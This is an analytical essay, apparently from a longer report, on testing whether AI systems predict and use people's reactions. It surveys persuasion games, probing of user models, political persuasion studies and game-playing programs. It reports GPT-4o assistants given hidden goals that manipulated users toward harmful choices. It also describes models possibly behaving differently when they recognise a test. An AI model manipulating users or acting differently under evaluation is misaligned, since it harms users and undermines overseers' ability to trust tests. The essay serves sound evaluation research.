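Testers can also set a task that is very hard to complete without predicting how someone else will react. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a persuasion game called MindGames for this purpose in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean understanding behaviour in terms of what people believe and want.

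In MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts about the proposals. The target doesn't know four of these facts, and to win, the persuader must reveal two of them and withhold the other two. The target keeps its original choice if the persuader reveals nothing, and picks the third proposal if the persuader reveals everything.

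The target is a program that always chooses whatever best fits its assigned preferences, given what it knows. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers anything. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask. A persuader who reveals facts at random n times, perhaps repeating some, wins with probability

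(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the probability of revealing neither harmful fact, and the bracketed term is the probability of having revealed both useful facts in that case. The product peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

In the hidden condition, people won 29% of games. OpenAI's o1-preview won 18%, which was not reliably more than the 10% that Moore and colleagues generously allowed for chance. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. The model struggled in the hidden condition mainly because it didn't ask enough questions. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. When the researchers made it choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, it won 80% of hidden games, though they ran only 20.

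The high scores in the revealed condition suggest that the model chose facts for their effect on the target. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, offer a more modest explanation for similar scores by a later model, o3, which may have matched facts to the target's stated preferences without understanding how beliefs and desires cause choices. Such matching could still involve a contingent model, because even a simple rule that the target will pick whatever looks best after a disclosure gives different predictions for different disclosures. Matching could also be a habit that involves no prediction. Testing the system with a target that picks whatever fits its preferences worst would help to distinguish prediction from habit.

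The 2026 study also used people as targets in place of the program. Some played a role with assigned preferences, and others acted on their own views.

| Persuader | Target | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Program | 29% | 22% |
| o3 | Program | 6% | 65% |
| People | People playing a role | 34% | 35% |
| o3 | People playing a role | 51% | 66% |
| People | People with their own views | 37% | 54% |
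| o3 | People with their own views | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance in the hidden condition. Against people playing a role, it won about half of the hidden games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. Given the same information, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of those games. Moore and colleagues think that people volunteered information, were willing to go along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose, and sometimes changed their minds about what mattered. The samples with human targets are small, at 18 to 62 games each, and o3's lead over human persuaders is statistically reliable only in the revealed condition. Even so, o3's success with people is poor evidence that it planned their reactions, because much the same approach failed when planning was necessary.

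No MindGames results appear to have been published for models newer than o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Other tasks suggest that newer models can take other people's beliefs into account when they plan, at least in simple settings. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, a model could make a character wrongly believe that an object is in the kitchen by showing it to her there and moving it after she leaves. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than human participants. It was also about as good at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them, so there was no sign of the gap found in rock, paper, scissors. But the characters did nothing on their own initiative,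 and their beliefs followed fixed rules.

Models do much worse when they have to find out or pass on what others need to know. In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents carry out household tasks in a simulated home. Each agent has private information, and some can enter only certain rooms or send only a few messages. None of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, completed any hard task three times out of three. On average, they correctly answered 45% of questions about what their teammates knew.

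The hard tasks came from a generator that worked mostly from examples that leading models had already failed, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that models don't act on what they know about others. On the standard tasks, one of Google's Gemini models succeeded in 39% of attempts and answered 27.5% of the questions about teammates correctly, so it did better at acting than at reporting. The teammates were AI agents, and models may plan differently around people.

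### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for a network's representation of its user in its internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues did this with a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They generated conversations with users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to recognise these attributes from the network's activity. The probes were right for 94% to 98% of new conversations. A dashboard beside the chat window showed users the attributes the probes had identified and let users change them.

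The researchers changed an attribute by shifting the network's activity in the direction associated with it, such as the direction for lower social class. This changed the chatbot's answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after this shift it answered that there were no direct flights.

An accurate probe can be weaker evidence than it seems, because the wording of a conversation may already give away the user's age or gender. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four well-known probing studies, including the one on users' attributes. Some of their claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. High accuracy on its own therefore doesn't show that a network has worked out anything about its user. Garg recommends comparing a probe's score R with a floor F, the score possible from simple features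 of the input, and a ceiling C, the score possible from the whole input:

U = (R − F) / (C − F).

A score of 0.6 is 83% of the way from a floor of 0.1 to a ceiling of 0.7, but only 14% of the way from a floor of 0.55 to a ceiling of 0.9. This criticism doesn't affect the Hawaii result, which shows that changing the network's activity changes its answers.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for reading and changing a network's beliefs about its user. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, then compressed its internal activity into 128 numbers that were enough to reproduce its answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, editing these numbers changed the targeted belief in 78% of tests, compared with 21% when they edited the uncompressed activity and 13% for a random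 change of the same size. The edits also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Changing the model's beliefs about the user's intentions affected whether it refused the same harmful request.

These results are good evidence that language models have human models and that their replies depend on these human models, but they don't show that the human models are contingent. A user's age doesn't depend on the chatbot's next reply, so a belief about it belongs with the system's other observations, *x* in the notation of the first section. The same is true of the user's present mood, although a reply could change it later. A chatbot could also refuse anyone who seems malicious without predicting how they would react to a refusal.

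To show contingency, researchers would have to find separate predictions of how the user would react to each candidate reply. For example, a probe might find that a chatbot predicts a 30% chance that the user gets angry at a blunt reply and a 10% chance at a gentle one. The probe should predict the user's reaction better than a classifier that sees only the words of the conversation and the reply. The predictions should also match what happens when researchers choose the replies at random.

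The next step would be to change one of these predictions and nothing else. If researchers raise the predicted chance of anger at the gentle reply to 60%, a chatbot that uses the prediction to avoid anger should switch to the blunt reply. They would then repeat the experiment with a chatbot told to provoke the user, perhaps as practice for a debate. It would normally choose the blunt reply, but the same change should make it choose the gentle one. If the change had only made the gentle wording less likely, the chatbot would move away from it under both goals.

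### How these tests can mislead

A system may behave differently if it recognises a test. Holmov and colleagues cite research that found that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely mention it. A chatbot could therefore avoid manipulative choices with anyone who seems to be testing it, and its replies might not reveal this. The MindGames program's canned answers would be especially easy to recognise as artificial. Inserting the choice into ordinary conversations makes the system less likely to recognise the test.

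The reasons a system gives can also be misleading, as Williams and colleagues warned about their chatbots' written reasoning. The museum chatbot might write that a visitor will like a story it would have told anyway. If the chatbot writes its reasoning first, the tester can change that sentence to "The visitor dislikes stories" and let the chatbot continue. If the chatbot still tells the story, the stated prediction probably wasn't the reason for its choice.

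A system can fail because it plans badly. A persuader in MindGames has to keep track of many facts over several turns, and if it loses track it will fail even if it predicts each reaction correctly. To help find the cause, testers can give the system the hidden information, or give it a puzzle of similar length that involves no people. Juneja and colleagues used a check of this kind, keeping only tasks that the agents could complete when they shared all their private information. A system that fails one task may still use its predictions in an easier one, where a single well-chosen sentence is enough.

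The table combines these tests with the paired-action test from the previous section.

| Predictions for different actions | Choice when people's response changes | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Differ** | Changes at once, and reverses when the goal does | The system uses a contingent model to choose | Whether it also does so in ordinary use |
| **Differ** | Stays the same | The system has a contingent model but didn't use it here | Whether a reminder or an easier task changes the result |
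| **Are the same** | Changes at once | The system may have predictions that its answers don't reveal | Whether its internal activity contains predicted reactions |
| **Are the same** | Changes only after feedback | The system adapts by trial and error | What the feedback rewards, and over what period |
| **Are the same** | Stays the same, but the system still influences people | Training or developers selected a habit that works | How that selection took place |
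| **Not tested, but a probe finds the user's age or mood** | Not tested | The system probably has a human model, which may or may not be contingent | Whether its predictions change in the paired-action test |

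## Worked example: a chatbot that advises voters and consumers

Suppose a campaign wants people in a town to vote for its candidate for mayor, and it has three AI systems:

- The *demographic program* predicts how someone will vote from their age, education, income and neighbourhood.
- The *message program* predicts how a message would change support for the candidate across the whole town.
- The *chatbot* talks to voters one at a time and predicts how each would respond to the statements it could make next.

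Nora and Omar are voters of the same age, education and income who live on the same street. If the campaign says nothing, each supports the candidate with probability 0.40. A statement about prices raises Nora's probability to 0.46 and Omar's to 0.41. A statement about crime raises Nora's to 0.41 and Omar's to 0.46. In the town, 60% of voters respond like Nora and 40% like Omar.

### What each system predicts and chooses

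The action is the statement that the campaign makes to a voter. The behaviour is whether the voter supports the candidate straight afterwards.

| System | Prediction for Nora (nothing / prices / crime) | Prediction for Omar (nothing / prices / crime) | Choice | Supporters per 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic program | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.40 | No preference | 400 if the campaign says nothing |
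| Message program | 0.40 / 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.44 / 0.43 | Prices for both | 440 |
| Chatbot | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.41 / 0.46 | Prices for Nora, crime for Omar | 460 |

The demographic program was trained on surveys conducted before the campaign began. It has no input for what the campaign says, so its human model is non-contingent. If making statements took any money or effort, a campaign that relied on the program would make none.

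The message program learned from trials in which voters received messages at random. Its two predictions are averages over the town:

Prices: 0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.44

Crime: 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.43.

It is contingent on the message but can't distinguish Nora from Omar, so it chooses prices for both and gains only 1 point with Omar. Even so, it wins 40 of the 60 extra supporters that the chatbot wins, so a campaign in this town can get most of the available influence without knowing anything about individual voters.

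The chatbot learned from conversations in which voters gave their opinions before and after talking. Its predictions are contingent on the statement it makes, and they differ between voters for the same statement. To check that the chatbot uses these predictions, a tester can swap the two numbers for Nora, so that it predicts 0.41 after a statement about prices and 0.46 after one about crime. If it uses them, it should then talk to her about crime.

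### How sending the messages makes the message program contingent

As with Centaur, whether the message program is contingent on its own actions depends on what someone connects it to. If a university built the program to study leaflets the parties had already printed, its only output would be a report for researchers, and its predictions would not depend on what that report contained.

Once the campaign connects the program to mailing software that sends voters the message with the highest predicted support, choosing the message becomes the system's action, so the predictions of 0.44 and 0.43 become action-conditioned.

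Campaign staff may read the program's ranking and send the messages themselves. If they always send the top-ranked message, ranking a message first has the same effect as sending it, and an auditor should treat the program and the staff as one system. If they often overrule the program, its predictions describe the effect of sending each message, but not the effect of recommending it.

### Simulated survey respondents

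A language model can do what the demographic program does. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, descriptions of real participants in American surveys. The model answered as each person might, and the researchers compared its answers with the real ones. *Generative AI voting*, a later paper, used language models to emulate voters from their personal traits, in the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and in a city's vote on local projects. It argues that fair ways of combining votes are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies.

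These simulations are non-contingent because the prompt contains a description of Nora and a question about how she votes, but nothing that the system might say to the real Nora. A correct vote total is also weak evidence that the prediction about her is right, because an error about Nora and an opposite error about Omar can cancel out.

A small change to the prompt makes the simulation depend on a message. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that language models could simulate digital focus groups for testing messages. The campaign would add the statement about prices to Nora's description, ask the model again and compare the answers. If the campaign then sent her the more successful message, the simulation would be a contingent model.

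### Checking the chatbot's predictions

To test the chatbot, the campaign takes 2,000 voters whom the chatbot expects to respond like Nora. It assigns 1,000 of them at random to hear the statement about prices and 1,000 to hear the one about crime. Suppose 46% of the first group and 41% of the second then support the candidate. The difference is 5 points, and its standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000) = 0.022.

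The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 0.7 to 9.3 points. The statement about prices probably works better on these voters, but its advantage could be much smaller or larger than the chatbot predicts.

This result doesn't show that the chatbot can distinguish between voters, because the message about prices might work better on everyone. The campaign also needs to test 2,000 voters whom the chatbot expects to respond like Omar. If the message about crime works better on them by 5 points, the two results differ by 10 points, with a confidence interval of about 3.9 to 16.1. A single test on the whole town would show only about 44% against 43%, with a margin of error of more than 4 points.

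The campaign would need many more people to show that individual predictions win more support overall. It would have to compare the chatbot's choices, which produce 46% support, with talking to everyone about prices, which produces 44%. Estimating that 2-point difference to within 1 point either way would take about 19,000 voters in each group.

### Persuasion without a prediction

Experiments with real people show chatbots can change political opinions, but most of these experiments don't show whether the chatbot predicted anyone's reaction. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly paired people with a chatbot that argued for one candidate in an election. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 US citizens took part, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence*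 (2025). Further experiments took place around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured their candidate and had more effect on people who opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In many of the experiments in this study and a British one, opponents shifted by 10 points or more (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

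The study randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot argued for, so it measures the effect of a whole conversation. The researchers told the chatbot to rely on facts and to acknowledge the person's views. A chatbot can follow those instructions without predicting how anyone will react to a particular sentence. The larger effect on opponents isn't a sign of prediction either, since people who already support a candidate have less room to increase their support.

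Even a fixed message can persuade. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people. Those who read persuasive messages written by language models changed their attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax more than those who did not. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for various policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and telling readers that an AI had written the message made no significant difference.

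Jones and Bergen give three reasons why a language model might produce persuasive text. Its training text may have contained examples of persuasion, its developers may have rewarded it for persuading, or someone may have prompted it to persuade. None of these requires the model to predict how people will react. Jones and Bergen treat the ability to represent what other people think as a separate mechanism that may also make a model more persuasive.

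### A chatbot that chooses replies by predicted effect

One large study did build a contingent model and use it to choose replies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion involving 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions.

They first trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, each cut off at different points. From each partial conversation, the model learned to predict how persuaded the person would be at the end. It also learned to predict the person's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped prevent overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data.

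In later conversations, a chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The trained model, called a *reward model*, predicted how persuasive each would be, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The reward model was contingent because it took candidate actions as inputs and the system used its predictions to choose between them. The researchers did not need probes to find it because they had built it as a separate component.

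Random assignment also tested the reward model's predictions, because only some participants talked to a chatbot that used it. With open-source language models, the reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. It would have added nothing if its scores had been unrelated to people's reactions. With models that AI companies had already trained extensively, it added only 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts may have been too similar to give the reward model much choice.

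The reward model may still have learned little about individuals. If it had learned only that people find facts persuasive, it would have chosen more persuasive replies for almost everyone. The results fit this explanation. With the open-source models, its choices raised the number of checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

### Why personal details added so little

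Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether information about the person made the chatbots more persuasive. They supplied it in three ways:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person had given for it, into the chatbot's prompt.
- They trained chatbots on conversations that came with such information, along with details such as age, education and party.
- They gave the same information to the reward model.

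On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No single method added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories that different people respond to the same message in much the same way.

In the town with Nora and Omar, individual predictions raise the gain from 4 points to 6, which is an increase of 50%. They would add only about 5% if 94% of voters responded like Nora. Talking to everyone about prices would then gain

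0.94 × 6 + 0.06 × 1 = 5.7 points,

compared with 6 for perfect individual predictions.

But the same 5% could come from a town where voters differ a great deal and the system can't tell who is who. Suppose half the voters respond like Nora and half like Omar. A system that picks a statement at random gains 3.5 points on average. One that uses personal details to pick the better statement 53.5% of the time gains

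0.535 × 6 + 0.465 × 1 = 3.675 points,

which is also 5% more. A small gain from personalisation therefore shows that these details didn't help much with these methods. It doesn't show how much a system with better predictions could gain.

The chatbots without personal details could still read what people wrote to them. The 0.43 points are only what the details added, so a chatbot might gain more than that by predicting reactions from the conversation itself. A 200-word message by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model was 2.94 points more persuasive. The conversation might have been more persuasive because the model adapted to the person or because it said more.

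Other results in the study support the simpler explanation. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies. Telling the chatbot to give a lot of facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to draw out the person's views before arguing was less effective than telling it only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

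### Chatbots against expert persuaders

People who persuade for a living presumably try to anticipate how their listeners will react, so a chatbot that out-persuades them might seem to predict reactions better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, human or AI persuaders tried to raise support for a policy through typed conversation. The table shows the change in support compared with a chat about something unrelated.

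| Persuader | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

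The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across human and AI persuaders, groups that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

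These results suggest that the AI won by supplying more information, which it could do without predicting reactions. The researchers had also told it to concentrate on information. But the tie with the coached debaters leaves open whether the slowed AI was anticipating its listeners as well as they were. Researchers could test this by hiding the listener's messages from some of the AI systems. If those systems persuaded people just as well, their success wouldn't depend on predicting individual reactions.

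In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI had been told to explain what a donation achieves, so this result too could come from a good script.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policies. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. A chatbot that correctly predicts what Nora will say straight after a conversation may therefore be badly wrong about how she will vote months later.

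### Assistants with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o, and to either financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

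The neutral assistant's instructions were to help the user. A second assistant had a hidden goal. Its instructions offered 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% (35.8% in the abstract) | 12.8% |
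| Hidden goal | 61.4% (62.3% in the abstract) | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract and results section give different values for two of the financial figures, but the gap between the neutral assistant and the others is large either way. Most participants also described the manipulative assistants as helpful. The decisions were hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how often people would spend real money on a bad product.

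Both assistants with a hidden goal had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions before replying, and to consider weaknesses connected with the user's personality. This looks like a request for a contingent model. But no group had an assistant with the hidden goal and without those instructions, so we can't tell from the study whether the reasoning made any difference. People may have moved to the harmful option simply because an assistant they trusted recommended it.

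The list of tactics added almost nothing, which is a further reason for doubt. The assistant with the list did use different tactics for financial and emotional decisions, but it could adapt to the subject in this way without predicting how an individual would react. A follow-up could give the assistant another participant's personality profile. If it persuaded people just as well with the wrong profile, then the correct profile wasn't helping.

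### Advice that depends on the facts or on the reaction

An adviser can choose what to recommend by what is true or by how the customer will react. Take a shop whose chatbot can recommend a plain fitness tracker, which suits a customer, or a premium one with features she doesn't need. The shop earns 5 on the plain tracker and 20 on the premium one. The chatbot predicts that she will buy the plain tracker with probability 0.50 if it recommends that one, and the premium tracker with probability 0.20 if it recommends that one instead. Expected earnings are

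Plain: 0.50 × 5 = 2.50

Premium: 0.20 × 20 = 4.00.

A chatbot that bases its advice on the facts recommends the plain tracker, and one that maximises the shop's earnings recommends the premium tracker. A tester can tell the two chatbots apart by changing the facts and the predicted reactions separately.

| What the tester changes | Advice based on the facts | Advice based on the predicted reaction |
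|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plain | Premium |
| The customer now needs the premium features, but the predicted reactions stay the same | Premium | Premium |
| The chance that she buys the premium tracker falls to 0.10, but her needs stay the same | Plain | Plain, because expected earnings fall to 2.00 |

In real life, a customer who needs the extra features is also more likely to buy them. The tester therefore has to state both the facts and the predicted reactions in the prompt, so that one can change without the other. If the chatbot recommends the premium tracker in all three cases, it may have a fixed habit of doing so, perhaps learned from user ratings.

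### Teaching also needs a contingent model

Advice can depend on predicted reactions and still be honest. Suppose a customer needs £1,000 and thinks a loan with 36 monthly payments of £35 is cheaper than one with 12 payments of £90, because each payment is smaller. In fact, the first loan costs £1,260 and the second £1,080. A chatbot could add up the payments for her or explain how lenders calculate interest. It predicts a 0.80 probability that she will understand if it adds up the payments, and 0.50 if it explains the interest. For an accountant, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.95.

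The chatbot needs a contingent model to pick the better explanation for each customer. The chatbot's honesty depends on what it is trying to get the customer to believe. If the longer loan had only 28 payments, it would cost £980, and an honest teacher would try to convince the customer that it was the cheaper one, but a salesman with a commission on the shorter loan would still recommend the shorter loan.

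The experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* came close to this kind of teaching. Participants first chose an answer to a question about an economic issue that many people misunderstand. The researchers then gave ChatGPT each participant's answer and asked it to persuade them of the view academic economists share. They let it choose its arguments, tone and style for their effect, but told it not to deceive anyone or make up evidence.

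ChatGPT had to work out for itself what economists agree on, so if it had got this wrong, it would have taught people something false by honest methods. It also persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased, so a teacher's contingent model has to include how the learner sees the teacher.

True statements can mislead if the speaker selects them for their effect. The campaign's statements to Nora and Omar may both be accurate, but Nora hears only about prices and Omar only about crime. Suppose the candidate also plans to raise bus fares, Nora takes the bus to work, and the chatbot predicts that mentioning the plan would lower her support to 0.35. If she asks how the candidate's plans affect her, a chatbot that bases its answer on the facts would mention the fare increase, while one that bases its answer on her predicted reaction would leave it out.

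Some designers try to prevent this through the chatbot's instructions. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* adds explicit constraints to the prompts of existing language models, to reduce risks such as false information and hidden influence on voters. A tester could check such a chatbot by asking it Nora's question twice, once with a note that the bus fares would put her off and once with a note that they wouldn't. It should tell her about the fares both times.

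## Worked example: programs that play games with people

The rules of a game fix the actions, the payoffs and the period, which makes a program's model of human behaviour easier to classify. Some game programs also reason carefully about an opponent's replies without having learned anything from people, a case that doesn't arise with advice.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Ann plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, whatever her opponent does. A program that counts her moves will settle on always playing paper, which earns

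0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25

a round. Its human model is non-contingent, which is right for Ann.

Ben reacts to the program's last move. With probability 0.8 he plays the move that would have beaten it, and he plays each of the other two moves with probability 0.1. After the program plays rock, he will probably play paper, so the best reply is scissors, which earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 on average. A program that always makes the best reply plays rock, scissors, paper and then rock again. Ben then plays each move one third of the time overall, so a program that only counted his moves would find nothing to exploit.

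The program that beats Ben makes non-contingent predictions. It takes its own last move as an input, but that move is in the past, and its choice this round can't affect Ben's because they move at the same time. The same rule would be a contingent model if the program used it to predict what Ben will do next round after each move it might make now. Looking ahead like this wouldn't help against Ben, because he is equally predictable after every move.

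Looking one round ahead helps against Cleo, who reacts only to rock. After the program plays rock, she plays paper with probability 0.8 and the other moves with probability 0.1 each. After anything else, she picks at random. A program that considers only the current round earns an average of 0.70 in the round after it plays rock. In other rounds every move earns zero on average, so it chooses at random and plays rock a third of the time. This means one round in four follows a rock, and the program earns 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 a round. A program that looks one round ahead plays rock whenever Cleo is about to pick at random, because this makes her next move predictable. It alternates rock and scissors and earns 0.35 a round, twice as much. Of the two programs, only the one that looks ahead uses a contingent model to choose its moves.

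### How people play, and who beats them

Real players are a little like Ann and a little like Ben. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six, with new random pairs every round. On average the students played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. Always playing paper against them would earn only about 0.04 a round. But their next move depended on the last result. Winners tended to repeat their move. When a win paid at least twice as much as a tie, losers were most likely to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's, which is Ben's rule.

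A program that exploits such habits may still lose. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, paired 194 students with one of eight bots for 300 rounds. Each bot tracked one kind of pattern in the student's moves and played whatever would beat the student's most likely next move. One bot tracked how students' moves related to its own previous move, so it would have found Ben's pattern. It lost to 22 of the 26 students who played it. To beat it, they had to notice how it was adapting to them and stay a step ahead. The bot predicted the next move from past ones but had no model of how people would respond to being exploited.

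People did worse against bots that tracked more complicated patterns. The simplest bots kept 3 running counts and the most complex kept 27. One of the most complex, for example, counted what a student did after each combination of the last result and the last change of move. All three of the most complex bots beat their opponents on average. These bots didn't look ahead either, so a program with a non-contingent model can reliably beat people if the pattern it exploits is too complicated for them to notice.

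Recent language models are good at finding patterns of this kind. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play against 15 bots and compared them with the 411 people in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024). Against bots with fixed patterns, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 found the patterns sooner and won more often than people. They clearly acted on what they had learned about their opponent, unlike Llama 2 in Riemer and colleagues' similar experiment.

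The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a program-writing system, to search for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best short program for people tracked only how often the opponent made each move. Those for the two Gemini models tracked how often each move followed each previous one, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even larger table. None of the programs represented an opponent who was modelling the player in return. The researchers treat these programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, since a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does. The opponents were bots, so the results provide little evidence about how well language models predict people.

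*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) uses a language-model agent that writes out hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, compares them with the moves so far and acts on the best hypothesis. A tester could check whether these hypotheses mention how the opponent would react to the agent's next move, and could edit them to see whether the agent's play changes.

### Poker without a model of people

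A poker program can play extremely well without any data about people. In 2015, researchers announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, plays very close to a Nash equilibrium, which *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em* defines as a pair of strategies, each of which does as well as possible against the other.

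One simplified hand shows how the calculation works. There are 10 chips in the pot. The program has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and its opponent has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The program can bet 10 chips or give up the pot. If it bets, the opponent can call by matching the bet, or fold. The program always bets with the unbeatable hand, so it only has to decide what share *b* of its worthless hands to bluff with.

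An opponent who always folded would lose the pot to every bluff, so the program would earn an average of

½ × 10 + ½ × 10b = 5 + 5b.

An opponent who always called would pay 10 extra chips to the unbeatable hand and win 10 from every bluff, so the program would earn

½ × 20 − ½ × 10b = 10 − 5b.

The opponent does best by folding if *b* is below one half and by calling if it is above. The program's worst-case earnings are highest at *b* = ½, where folding and calling are equally good for the opponent and the program earns 7.5 chips a hand either way.

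This calculation considers the best reply to every strategy the program could adopt, but it uses no observations of people. Real poker has far too many situations to solve by hand, so Cepheus's developers used counterfactual regret minimisation. The lecture slides *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* explain that the program repeatedly plays against a copy of itself. In each situation it records its regret for every action, which is how much more that action would have earned than its current mix of actions. It then plays the actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret. If the copy folds too often, the regret for bluffing grows and the program bluffs more, so the copy starts to call more. Over many rounds, the process approaches an equilibrium.

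A program can earn more than the equilibrium strategy if it learns how a particular opponent plays. Dan calls only 30% of bets, so bluffing with every worthless hand earns 8.5 chips a hand against him, as the table shows.

| Program's strategy | Dan calls 30% of bets | Dan calls 50% | Dan always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (bluff with half the worthless hands) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always bluff | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
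| Never bluff | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The exploiting program learned its 30% figure from a person. If it also recorded that Dan calls 60% of small bets, it would have a contingent model of how he responds to bet size. But it treats his calling rates as fixed, however often it bluffs. If he notices the bluffs and starts calling every time, its earnings fall to 5.0. The gym's program made the same mistake when it offered everyone a free month.

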